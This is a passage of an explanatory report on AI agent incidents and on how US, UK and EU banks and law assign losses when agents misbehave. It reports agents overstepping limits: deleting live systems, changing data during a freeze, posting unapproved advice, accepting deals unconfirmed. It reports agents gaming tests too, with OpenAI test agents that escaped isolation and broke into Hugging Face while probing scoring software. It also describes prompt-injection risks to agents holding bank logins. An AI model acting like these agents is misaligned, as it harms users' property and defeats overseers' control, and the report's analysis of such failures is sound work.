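The closest of these cases to a successful attack through untrusted content involved a cryptocurrency agent developed by Nik Pash, who works for OpenAI. SMARTmania's *Šílená chyba umělé inteligence. Robot uvěřil vtipu a během sekundy rozdal miliony*, a Czech report, calls the agent Lobster Wilde. Pash gave it an account on X and a wallet containing about £37,000 in cryptocurrency. It also held about 5% of all units of LOBSTAR, a novelty token associated with the agent.

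In February 2026, three days after the agent started, a stranger on X jokingly asked it for a small sum to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent tried to send 52,439 LOBSTAR tokens but sent all it had, more than 52 million, worth about £185,000 on paper. No bank or card issuer could reverse the transfer. The recipient quickly sold most of the tokens, but for much less than £185,000 because there were few buyers.

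The joke contained no hidden instructions, so it hardly counts as a prompt injection, but it did get an agent to give its owner's property to a stranger. At the same price, the intended gift would have been worth only about £185, so nearly all of the loss came from the wrong amount. The agent gave about 1,000 times what it intended, possibly because of a misplaced decimal point.

A limit on each transfer would have kept the loss close to the intended gift, and keeping fewer tokens in the wallet would also have reduced the loss. Neither would have stopped the agent from treating the story about the uncle as true.

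The report is second-hand, although anyone can check the transfers on the public Solana blockchain. People who owned the token also had a financial interest in spreading the story, because the publicity helped push the token's total market value above £8 million within a day.

### Agents at large technology companies

The previous cases involve individuals and small firms. Axios' *Welcome to the AI agent arms race* (2026) describes two incidents inside much larger companies with their own security staff.

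At Amazon Web Services, a cloud computing provider, an employee misconfigured an agent's permissions. The agent deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage. Axios reported this, citing the Financial Times. At Meta, an in-house agent posted advice on an internal forum without an employee's approval. A second employee followed the advice, giving staff access to sensitive company and customer information. Meta says it has no evidence that anyone looked at the data.

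The Amazon incident clearly supports narrower permissions, because the permissions themselves were the mistake. The Meta incident is closer to the chatbot stage, because the agent only wrote text and a person did the damage by acting on it. Removing the agent's permission to post would have prevented this incident, but the employee might have received the same bad advice in a private conversation.

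In the largest incident, in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had approved, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thinks the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring software worked.

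The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI and METR published their detailed reports on 26 August, 44 days after the attack ended. In the meantime, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its model training for two weeks. On 9 September, Fortune cited researchers who said OpenAI's agents had reached at least 12 more websites.

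The public can wait much longer to hear about an incident. In June 2026, a developer's agents reached a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. This became public only in September, so a count of such incidents made in August would have missed it.

The agents in the Hugging Face case were supposed to be hacking something, whereas the passenger's agent only has to get a refund. The case is good evidence that agents can pursue a goal far outside the place where their developer meant to keep them, but we can't infer much from it about how often an agent with an airline login would try to get into another customer's account.

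### Sorting the cases by cause

Most of these cases have more than one cause. Yue's agent lost an instruction, but it also had more access than it needed, and no software made it wait for her approval. The table puts each case under the cause that seems most important.

| Main cause | Case | What went wrong | Would a narrower credential have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood or lost instruction | Yue's email | Compaction removed the instruction to wait | Yes. Read-only access was enough for the task |
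| Misunderstood or lost instruction | Replit | The agent changed live data during a freeze | Yes, if it could change only a copy |
| Excessive access | PocketOS | A token in use for a test task also worked on live data | Yes, if Railway offered one |
| Excessive access | Amazon Web Services | An employee set the permissions wrongly | Yes |
| Missing confirmation | Davos | The agent accepted a price while its user slept | Only by stopping it from sending messages |
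| Missing confirmation | Meta's in-house agent | It posted advice that nobody had approved | Partly, since a person still had to follow the advice |
| Attack, or something close to one | Lobster Wilde | A stranger asked for money and the agent sent the wrong amount | No, but a cap would have made the loss small |
| Pursuit of a goal beyond its scope | Hugging Face | Agents left their test and broke into another company | No. They had no permission to be there in the first place |

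Narrower credentials would have prevented the four cases of deletion, because in each one the agent could change something that its task did not require it to change. Better instructions are a weaker remedy, because an instruction in the context doesn't remove a permission. Lemkin and Yue had both told their agents not to act without approval, and Heyneman's agent also went against what he had asked. DTap's controlled tests support the same conclusion.

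The Davos case is harder because the permission that caused the trouble also made the agent useful. The same is true of many errands. The passenger's agent can't claim a refund unless it can submit a form on the airline's website, and the button for accepting a voucher may be on the same page. Only the airline could issue a credential that lets the agent claim a refund but not accept a voucher.

Recovery depended on other parties. Lemkin and Crane got their data back because the company storing it had kept an older copy, whether or not the customer knew. Heyneman got out of most of his commitment because the organisers apparently settled for less. Pash had nobody to ask. Before connecting an agent to an account, it may be most useful to find out whether the account provider can reverse a deletion or a payment, and for how long afterwards.

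### Why the cases don't give a failure rate

Kyle Wild, a software engineer in Berkeley, told the New York Times that he uses an agent to pay parking tickets and send texts to friends and restaurants. Nobody counts errands like these, so we can't calculate a rate from eight incidents.

The share of failures that become public is also unknown. If k is the number of known cases, r the share of serious failures that anyone reports and N the number of tasks, then the chance of a serious failure is roughly

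p = k / (r × N).

Suppose people gave agents 100 million tasks over the period in which these eight incidents took place. If half of all serious failures became public, there were 16 failures, or about one in 6 million tasks. If only one in 10,000 became public, there were 80,000, or one in 1,250 tasks. The task count and the reporting rates are invented, but the case reports don't rule out either result. An airline passenger could reasonably ignore the first risk, but would probably not give an agent her bank login at the second.

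The cases that become public are unusual. Yue's first post had close to 10 million views by early March, surely because of her job title. A dentist whose agent had deleted a few hundred emails would have complained only to friends. Nearly everyone in these stories works in technology, partly because people in technology tried agents first and partly because they have an audience.

Public accounts can also exaggerate the damage. Within two weeks, a conference speaker had described Yue's loss of a few hundred emails as the loss of an entire mailbox. Lemkin and Crane recovered their data, but that news came after reports of the loss, and recoveries are less newsworthy. Anyone who collects incidents from first reports will therefore overstate the permanent losses.

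Several of these accounts also rely on what the agent wrote afterwards. Crane put the agent's "confession" in his title. But a model asked why it did something produces a plausible explanation, which may have little to do with what caused the action. Replit's agent was wrong even about whether a rollback was possible, which is a much simpler question. Logs of the commands and the permissions in force are far better evidence. Crawford asked for something similar at the conference, an audit that follows the whole chain and establishes what went wrong and who is responsible. Few of the people in these cases had the means to carry one out.

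Some biases work in the opposite direction, since companies have good reasons to keep quiet about mistakes that customers haven't noticed. Meta confirmed its forum incident to Axios, while The Information provided further details, and Axios got its account of the Amazon outage from another newspaper. There are presumably similar incidents that no reporter has heard about, though we can't tell how many.

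Small losses are even less likely to become public, because the person who suffers them may not notice. Employees in Anthropic's trading experiment rated their deals equally fair whether a strong or a weak model had negotiated for them. If a shopping agent overpays by $15 for a pair of shoes, its owner still gets the shoes and may not realize there is a loss to report.

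## Bank rules, merchant disputes and the law on who pays

When an agent causes a loss, the customer, the bank, the shop or the agent's maker has to bear it. In October and November 2026, several large American banks changed their contracts to make the customer bear these losses. They did so after Meta launched Muse and as reports appeared that agents were already working in people's bank accounts.

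### The reports of October 2026

On 22 October, Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that banks were finding AI agents inside customers' accounts. Axios named Morgan Stanley, JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo, according to Gulf News. Some agents had contacted customer service centres, and some had apparently tried to do things their users hadn't asked for. Reuters, citing two unnamed sources of its own, reported the same day that major banks were blocking outside agents.

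Reuters confirmed the blocking, but IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* notes that the claim that agents exceeded their instructions came only from Axios. It is also hard for a bank to tell when an agent has done so. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) notes that a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the customer told it to do. A transfer that looks strange to the bank may therefore be what the customer asked for.

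Morgan Stanley told Axios that it had not seen rogue agents on its platforms, but it was blocking outside agents. Gulf News found no confirmed report of a customer losing money through the activity that Axios and Reuters described.

The brokerage Charles Schwab gave the only figure. Its chief executive, Rick Wurster, said it was blocking agents, including Muse, 10 to 20 times a week. He called that "not many" and thought few people were using agents for their finances yet. The figure covers only agents that Schwab recognised.

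### The customer's permission and the bank's

If the passenger gives an agent her bank password, she has allowed it into her account, but her bank may not have. If she connects it through an open banking provider that the bank accepts, both she and the bank have allowed it. Someone who steals the password has permission from neither her nor the bank.

Most of the activity in the October reports seems to have been of the first kind. The Blaze's *Banks warn customers* (2026) adds that an Axios reporter told CBS News some agents appeared to have got in without permission. That would be a break-in, which calls for a different response than a customer sharing her login does.

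A bank has good reason to block an agent that lacks its permission, but the lack of permission doesn't make the agent's transfers legally unauthorised. In Dunya News' *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (2026), a person in the banking industry says transactions can't be deemed unauthorised if the customer shared her credentials. This person is unnamed and has an obvious interest, but the law mostly supports the claim.

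### What the banks changed

The details below come mainly from the banks' statements, National Law Review's coverage, The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts*, Realtid's *Bankerna* and TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*.

| Institution | What it blocks | What an agent may still read | Who bears the loss if a customer lets an agent in | Date |
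|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Logins with the customer's credentials, transfers and bill payments | Balances and other data, through providers such as Plaid | The customer | Block announced 13 October 2026; sources disagree on the date of the terms |
| Citi | Logins and transactions by outside agents | Limited data, through certain open banking providers | The customer, even if the agent leaks her login or someone hacks it | Block confirmed 16 October; new terms in mid-November |
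| Charles Schwab | Unauthorised agents, including Muse | Balances and research, through connections it is still building | No specific rule reported | 16 October |
| Wells Fargo | Nothing outright, but it may block any agent | Whatever the customer lets it see | The customer | 24 November |
| Bank of America | It limits agents' access to deposits and wants a person to approve money leaving | No specific rule reported | Undecided in October | 14 October; warning to customers on 27 October |
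| PNC | No specific block reported | No specific rule reported | The customer | Mid-November |

National Law Review says that Chase's new terms take effect on 1 January 2027, but Realtid says that Chase changed them on 27 October. Both could be right if Chase published the terms in October and they apply to existing customers from January. TechRadar lists Bank of America among the banks that had changed their terms, but Realtid mentions only a warning not to give agents login details.

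Chase forbids outside parties from logging in with a customer's credentials and holds the customer responsible if she lets one do so. The second rule would be unnecessary if the first worked perfectly, so Chase presumably expects some agents to log in undetected.

Schwab plans to let agents connect through the Model Context Protocol, but it would decide what each connection can read and would not let agents start transactions. The protocol doesn't make connections read-only by itself.

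### Wells Fargo's agreement

Wells Fargo went furthest in describing what happens when an agent acts. Its customers accept the new agreement by continuing to use online banking after 24 November. The bank's summary for customers, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), says that it "may" treat requests from an AI tool as if they came from the customer. But the agreement itself, as quoted in Faisal's *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (2026), says that an agent's instructions "are deemed to have been initiated and authorized directly by you, without further verification". A customer who read only the summary might think the bank would consider each case.

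Realtid reports that the customer must also withdraw an agent's access in time, keep proof of this and show it to the bank on request. She remains liable until the bank has been told. A spokesperson said customers can grant and withdraw an agent's access outside the bank's systems, so the bank can't always tell when they do. That is true, but a customer who disconnects an agent in an app may not think to take a screenshot as proof.

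The bank already treated human helpers much the same way. Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026), in the version that took effect in May, lets a customer appoint a delegate, such as a relative who pays her bills. All the delegate's actions count as authorised, "including those you did not want or intend". But each delegate gets a separate username and password, and the customer can restrict some helpers to viewing the account. Wells Fargo has so far made customers responsible for agents' actions too, but its summary doesn't show that it gives agents separate logins. With separate logins, a bank could tell an agent from the customer and block the agent without affecting her access.

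### Regulation E

A bank can't decide by contract alone who pays. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E, the federal rule that implements it, protect American consumers when money leaves their bank accounts electronically. They cover online transfers and debit card payments, but not credit cards or business accounts.

A transfer is unauthorised under Regulation E if it meets three conditions:

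1. A person other than the consumer started it.
2. That person had no actual authority to do so.
3. The consumer received no benefit from it.

However, if the consumer gave that person her *access device*, that person's transfers do not count as unauthorised until she tells the bank that the person may no longer make them. An access device is a card, code or other means of reaching the account, and Wells Fargo's agreement explicitly includes a username and password.

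The official commentary on the regulation applies the exception to a consumer who lends a card to a relative or colleague. If the borrower spends more than agreed, the consumer is fully liable until she notifies the bank. But under the commentary, if someone gets the access device through robbery or fraud, the transfers are unauthorised, even if the consumer handed it over.

The law limits a consumer's loss from an unauthorised transfer. If her access device is lost or stolen, she owes at most $50 when she tells the bank within two business days of finding out, and usually at most $500 when she takes longer. If she doesn't report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days of the bank sending the statement that shows it, she can lose everything taken after those 60 days. In a dispute, the bank has to prove that the transfer was authorised.

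The Act also bars any agreement from waiving the rights it gives consumers. If a transfer is unauthorised under the law, a clause that "deems" it authorised can't change that. Wells Fargo's May agreement allows for this limit, holding the customer solely responsible for a delegate's transactions "unless prohibited by applicable law".

This protection has limited value because a person who gives an agent her password has probably triggered the exception. The new terms therefore often lead to the same result as the regulation alone. The Consumer Bankers Association (CBA) makes this argument in a paper, though it says only that the consumer "may be liable". The new terms matter more when the regulation favors the customer, because a customer who believes the terms may not file a claim.

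The word "person" is another difficulty, because in Regulation E it means a human being or an organisation, and an AI agent is neither. A court could treat the agent as a tool, but then the customer started the transfer herself and the first condition fails. It could also treat the agent's maker as the person to whom she gave her password, but then the exception applies and she is no better off.

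### An agent told to "reduce my bills"

Suppose the passenger gives an agent her bank login and tells it to "reduce my bills". The agent finds a company that offers to negotiate with her phone and internet providers, and sends it an advance fee of $2,000 from her account. The company fails to get her bills reduced. She says she wanted lower bills and never agreed to the payment.

The bank would say that she supplied the login, that the agent was pursuing the goal she had set, and that the bank could not have known her limits. She would reply that she had given the agent permission to look for savings, not to spend $2,000. Kacy Kim, a marketing professor at Bryant University, similarly told Wired that consumers approve goals and not every click.

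On these facts, the bank has the better argument, because the commentary covers almost the same situation, in which someone borrows a card and uses it beyond what the cardholder allowed. But small changes to the facts could reverse the result. The last column below is an interpretation of the regulation, because official guidance on agents is still lacking.

| What happened | The bank's reading | The customer's reading | Who probably bears the $2,000 |
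|---|---|---|---|
| The agent paid, and she had told the bank nothing | She gave it her login | She approved a goal, not the payment | She does |
| She disconnected it in its app on Monday, but it kept her login and paid on Tuesday | Nobody had told the bank | The agent's authority had ended | She does, unless the agent's maker repays her |
| She told the bank on Monday, and the agent paid on Tuesday | It may want proof that she withdrew access | Her notice ended the exception | The bank, once it has had a reasonable chance to act |
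| A thief tricked the agent into revealing her password, then logged in and took the money | Her contract covers leaks by her agent | The thief got the password by fraud | Probably the bank, though its contract may say otherwise |
| A hidden instruction on a web page made the agent send the money to a thief | Her own agent made the transfer | The thief was really behind it | Unclear |

If the agent had used the $2,000 to pay off part of her credit card debt, her case would be weaker still, because she would have received a benefit even if it left her short of cash for the rent.

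The customer can protect herself most easily in the third row's situation, where calling her bank does more for her than any setting in the agent's app. The call helps only if the bank can act on it. National Law Review advises banks to have staff record the agent's name and provider, and to be able to replace the customer's credentials and reset her registered devices. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, asked American Banker what would happen if a customer could prove she had told an agent to stop and it carried on anyway. Under Regulation E, the answer seems to depend on whether she had also told the bank.

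The case in the last row is the hardest, and the one prompt injection is most likely to cause. The thief never had her login, so the rule about access devices obtained by fraud doesn't clearly apply. A court might say that the thief started the transfer by controlling the agent, or that the agent exceeded its instructions, as a careless relative might. A signed spending mandate would help show what she had authorised, but evidence that the agent broke its limits doesn't help her much if the law holds her liable even when it breaks them.

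### Paying by card

The passenger would have more protection if the agent had paid with a credit card. U.S. law limits her liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50. It also lets her dispute a charge for goods that never arrived or that differ from what the seller agreed to deliver. Regulation E gives her no such right for debit card purchases, although the card network's own rules may help.

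Neither law gives her much help if the agent buys the wrong shoes and the shop delivers what the agent ordered. American Express is offering to cover some of these cases. Tearsheet's *How American Express is fixing the weak link in agentic commerce* says that Amex's Agent Purchase Protection extends safeguards to purchases that AI agents make. The customer enrols the agent, sets spending limits and preferred merchants in the Amex app, and gives the agent a token in place of the card number.

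This is nearly the opposite of the banks' approach, probably for commercial reasons. A card company earns money when its customers buy things, so it gains if they trust an agent to shop. A bank gains when customers leave their cash in accounts that pay almost no interest. American Express can also identify the agent that is paying and enforce the limit, while a bank can do neither when an agent uses a customer's password.

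### Amazon v. Perplexity

Unlike banks, shops are mainly concerned about who deals with their customers. Amazon sued Perplexity, the maker of the Comet browser, over this in November 2025. (Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* dates the lawsuit to March 2026, which seems to be when Amazon won its first ruling.) Comet's agent can log in to a user's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon said Perplexity was covertly entering private customer accounts, had disguised the agent as an ordinary Chrome browser and had ignored requests to stop.

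Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. Under the federal law it had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information from it and caused a loss of at least $5,000 within a year.

In March 2026 a federal judge in California found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken the law and temporarily barred its agent, Comet, from Amazon. On 4 August the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals lifted the ban. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* calls this the first federal appeals ruling on whether agents can legally access online platforms for users. The court reasoned that the user, rather than Perplexity, accessed Amazon's computers, because Comet needs a user's direction to go there. Perplexity therefore probably hadn't broken a law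 against unauthorised access.

The judges also considered the public interest, writing that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026).

Amazon then asked the full court to reconsider, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", as Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports. On 10 September the court left its ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The appeals court ruled only on whether Amazon was likely enough to win to deserve a temporary ban, and the trial court in San Francisco still has to decide the rest of the case.

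The ruling is good for agent makers but could hurt their customers. If a user "accesses" Amazon whenever her agent does, a bank might argue that she also starts every transfer her agent makes. If a court agreed, the first condition in Regulation E would not be met, and she would pay. A court wouldn't have to accept this argument, because the hacking law and Regulation E differ in purpose and wording. Still, an agent maker that has argued in one case that the user is in control will find it awkward to argue in another that the agent acted alone.

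### Shops and airlines that block agents

The Ninth Circuit didn't order Amazon to serve agents. National Law Review reports that Amazon has used technical measures to block Muse, and that Delta and Yelp have also blocked agents. The Blaze adds the department store Kohl's, and says that United Airlines blocked unauthorised agents from booking flights ahead of the Christmas season. The passenger's agent could therefore have a valid card, a spending mandate and her full permission, and still be unable to book her flight to Denver.

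Amazon says Comet creates security risks, and the controlled tests of browser agents make that concern reasonable. Amazon also has money at stake. Perplexity called the lawsuit an attempt to keep out agents because they "don't have eyeballs" to see Amazon's advertising. Amazon directs shoppers to its Alexa assistant, so it evidently doesn't object to shopping software of its own.

### What the banks and agent makers want

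The banks' security argument is sound, because an agent can do so much with a customer's password. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, argued in a blog post that one successful prompt injection could empty an account. It called agents' resistance to such attacks "not nearly good enough", according to FedScoop's *Treasury nominee noncommittal on responsibility for rogue AI agents in accounts*. Business Today's *US banks clamp down on transactional AI tools* quotes Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, as saying there could be thousands of rogue agents.

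But blocking agents also protects the banks' cheap deposits, which agents could move to accounts that pay more interest. JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest. According to a report by the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, paying 3% on that money would cost them $47 billion a year, close to half their combined earnings.

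Either motive would lead a bank to let agents read balances but not move money, so it is hard to tell how much each one matters. It will be easier once a bank can recognise an agent and limit what it does. If the bank then lets the agent pay a $90 phone bill but not move $5,000 to the customer's own savings account elsewhere, security will be a poor explanation. The banks are also building their own assistants. Citi's new terms on outside agents don't apply to the bank's own AI tools, so customers face no extra liability for using those.

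The agent makers want access that customers control. Meta is developing a protocol called Poppy, which would let a company identify when a personal agent is acting for one of its customers. TechRadar reports that Google and Anthropic have introduced tools that let their assistants analyse a user's spending but not pay for anything. That limit removes much of the danger for now, but the user's data could still leak.

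David Sacks, a technology investor who may gain from wider use of agents, argued after the October reports that customers sharing their logins with agents was "in no way" a cyberattack, though it might break a bank's terms. He wants banks to support agents that users direct, and gave Muse's connection to American Express as an example because the customer can grant, limit and revoke it. He accepted read-only access as an interim step and agreed that full access with the customer's own credentials needs caution. His position is closer to what Schwab is building than it appears from the public argument. The remaining disagreement is mostly about when agents may move money and who pays for their mistakes.

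### Who regulators think should pay

At a banking conference in November, a New York enforcement attorney said that AI providers should bear the losses when their software exceeds its instructions. Scott Bessent, the U.S. Treasury secretary, told Congress in September that AI companies should be "liable for what they build and generate". He was talking about AI in general, and neither statement changes the law.

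There is a good economic argument for making providers pay for their agents' mistakes. A provider can fix a flaw for millions of users at once, whereas a customer can only decide whether to use the product. Having to pay would also give the provider a reason to test harder. But a provider can't easily tell a real mistake from a purchase that a customer regrets, and somebody could tell an agent to spend $2,000 and later deny it. A provider that had to cover such claims would probably charge more or refuse to let its agent handle money. Fortune (2026) describes a proposal that draws on solutions from other industries, such as the performance bonds that builders post and the escrow accounts that online marketplaces use to hold a buyer's money.

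The Treasury has not taken a position on who should be responsible if a rogue agent makes an unauthorised transfer, the case that worries customers most. Rebekah Jurata, a nominee for a senior Treasury post, said there were "a lot of unanswered questions" when asked about it at a Senate hearing. The Federal Reserve declined to comment on its talks with the banks. According to The Paypers, regulators have privately welcomed the banks' restrictions, and officials think the law on authorisation and liability may need clarifying. FINRA, which oversees American brokers, had already warned its members in December 2025 about agents that act "beyond the user's actual or intended scope and authority".

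An open banking rule may settle part of the dispute. In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau required banks to share account data with third parties authorised by the customer, and barred them from charging for it. Banks sued, a court stopped the bureau from enforcing the rule, and the first deadline passed on 1 April 2026 without effect. The bureau sent a revised proposal for White House review in August. It still has to decide whether banks may charge for access and who counts as a customer's authorised representative, which could include the maker of the customer's AI agent. Because the rule is about sharing data, even its original form would not have required a bank to let an agent send a transfer.

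Regulators outside the United States face the same problem. PYMNTS's *Regulators Converge on Twin Compliance Challenges From AI Agents* (2026) reports that on 16 November officials on opposite sides of the world asked how a bank can tell whether a customer's agent has authority to move her money.

### The United Kingdom and the European Union

British banks have more to lose than American banks from agents that fall for scams. Since October 2024 they have had to reimburse up to £85,000 per claim to victims of *authorised push payment fraud*, in which a criminal deceives someone into sending money. The sending and receiving banks split the cost equally. Callsign, which sells fraud detection to banks, puts losses from this kind of fraud at £576.4 million in 2025, up 19% from 2024. Regulation E gives Americans no comparable right when they are deceived into making a payment themselves.

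The British rule was written for people who are deceived. If a criminal deceives the passenger into telling her agent to pay him, she would seem to have a claim. If a hidden instruction deceives only the agent, the bank could argue that its customer was not deceived. If the agent pays $2,000 to a useless but honest company, there is no fraud to reimburse. She might instead argue that she never consented to the payment. British banks must normally refund payments made without consent, unless the customer was grossly negligent with her login. A bank could argue that giving the login to an agent was grossly negligent.

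In the EU, the customer must approve the exact amount and recipient of most online transfers, for example in her bank's app, so an agent with only her password usually can't complete one. The approval step gives her a chance to notice that $2,000 is about to leave her account, but it doesn't determine who pays after a mistake.

### Why court decisions may be slow to come

The banks' contracts show who the banks think should pay, but are much weaker evidence of who will. A dispute may end without a ruling because the customer has read the new terms and accepts the bank's refusal, or because the bank refunds a sympathetic customer to avoid bad publicity.

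Wells Fargo's May agreement also sends most disputes to binding arbitration and bars customers from joining a class action. The passenger would have to argue over her $2,000 alone, and the arbitrator's decision would not bind a court in the next customer's case. Amazon and Perplexity could afford to take their dispute to an appeals court within nine months. That is one reason the law is already clearer on whether agents may access an online shop than on who pays for what they do there.
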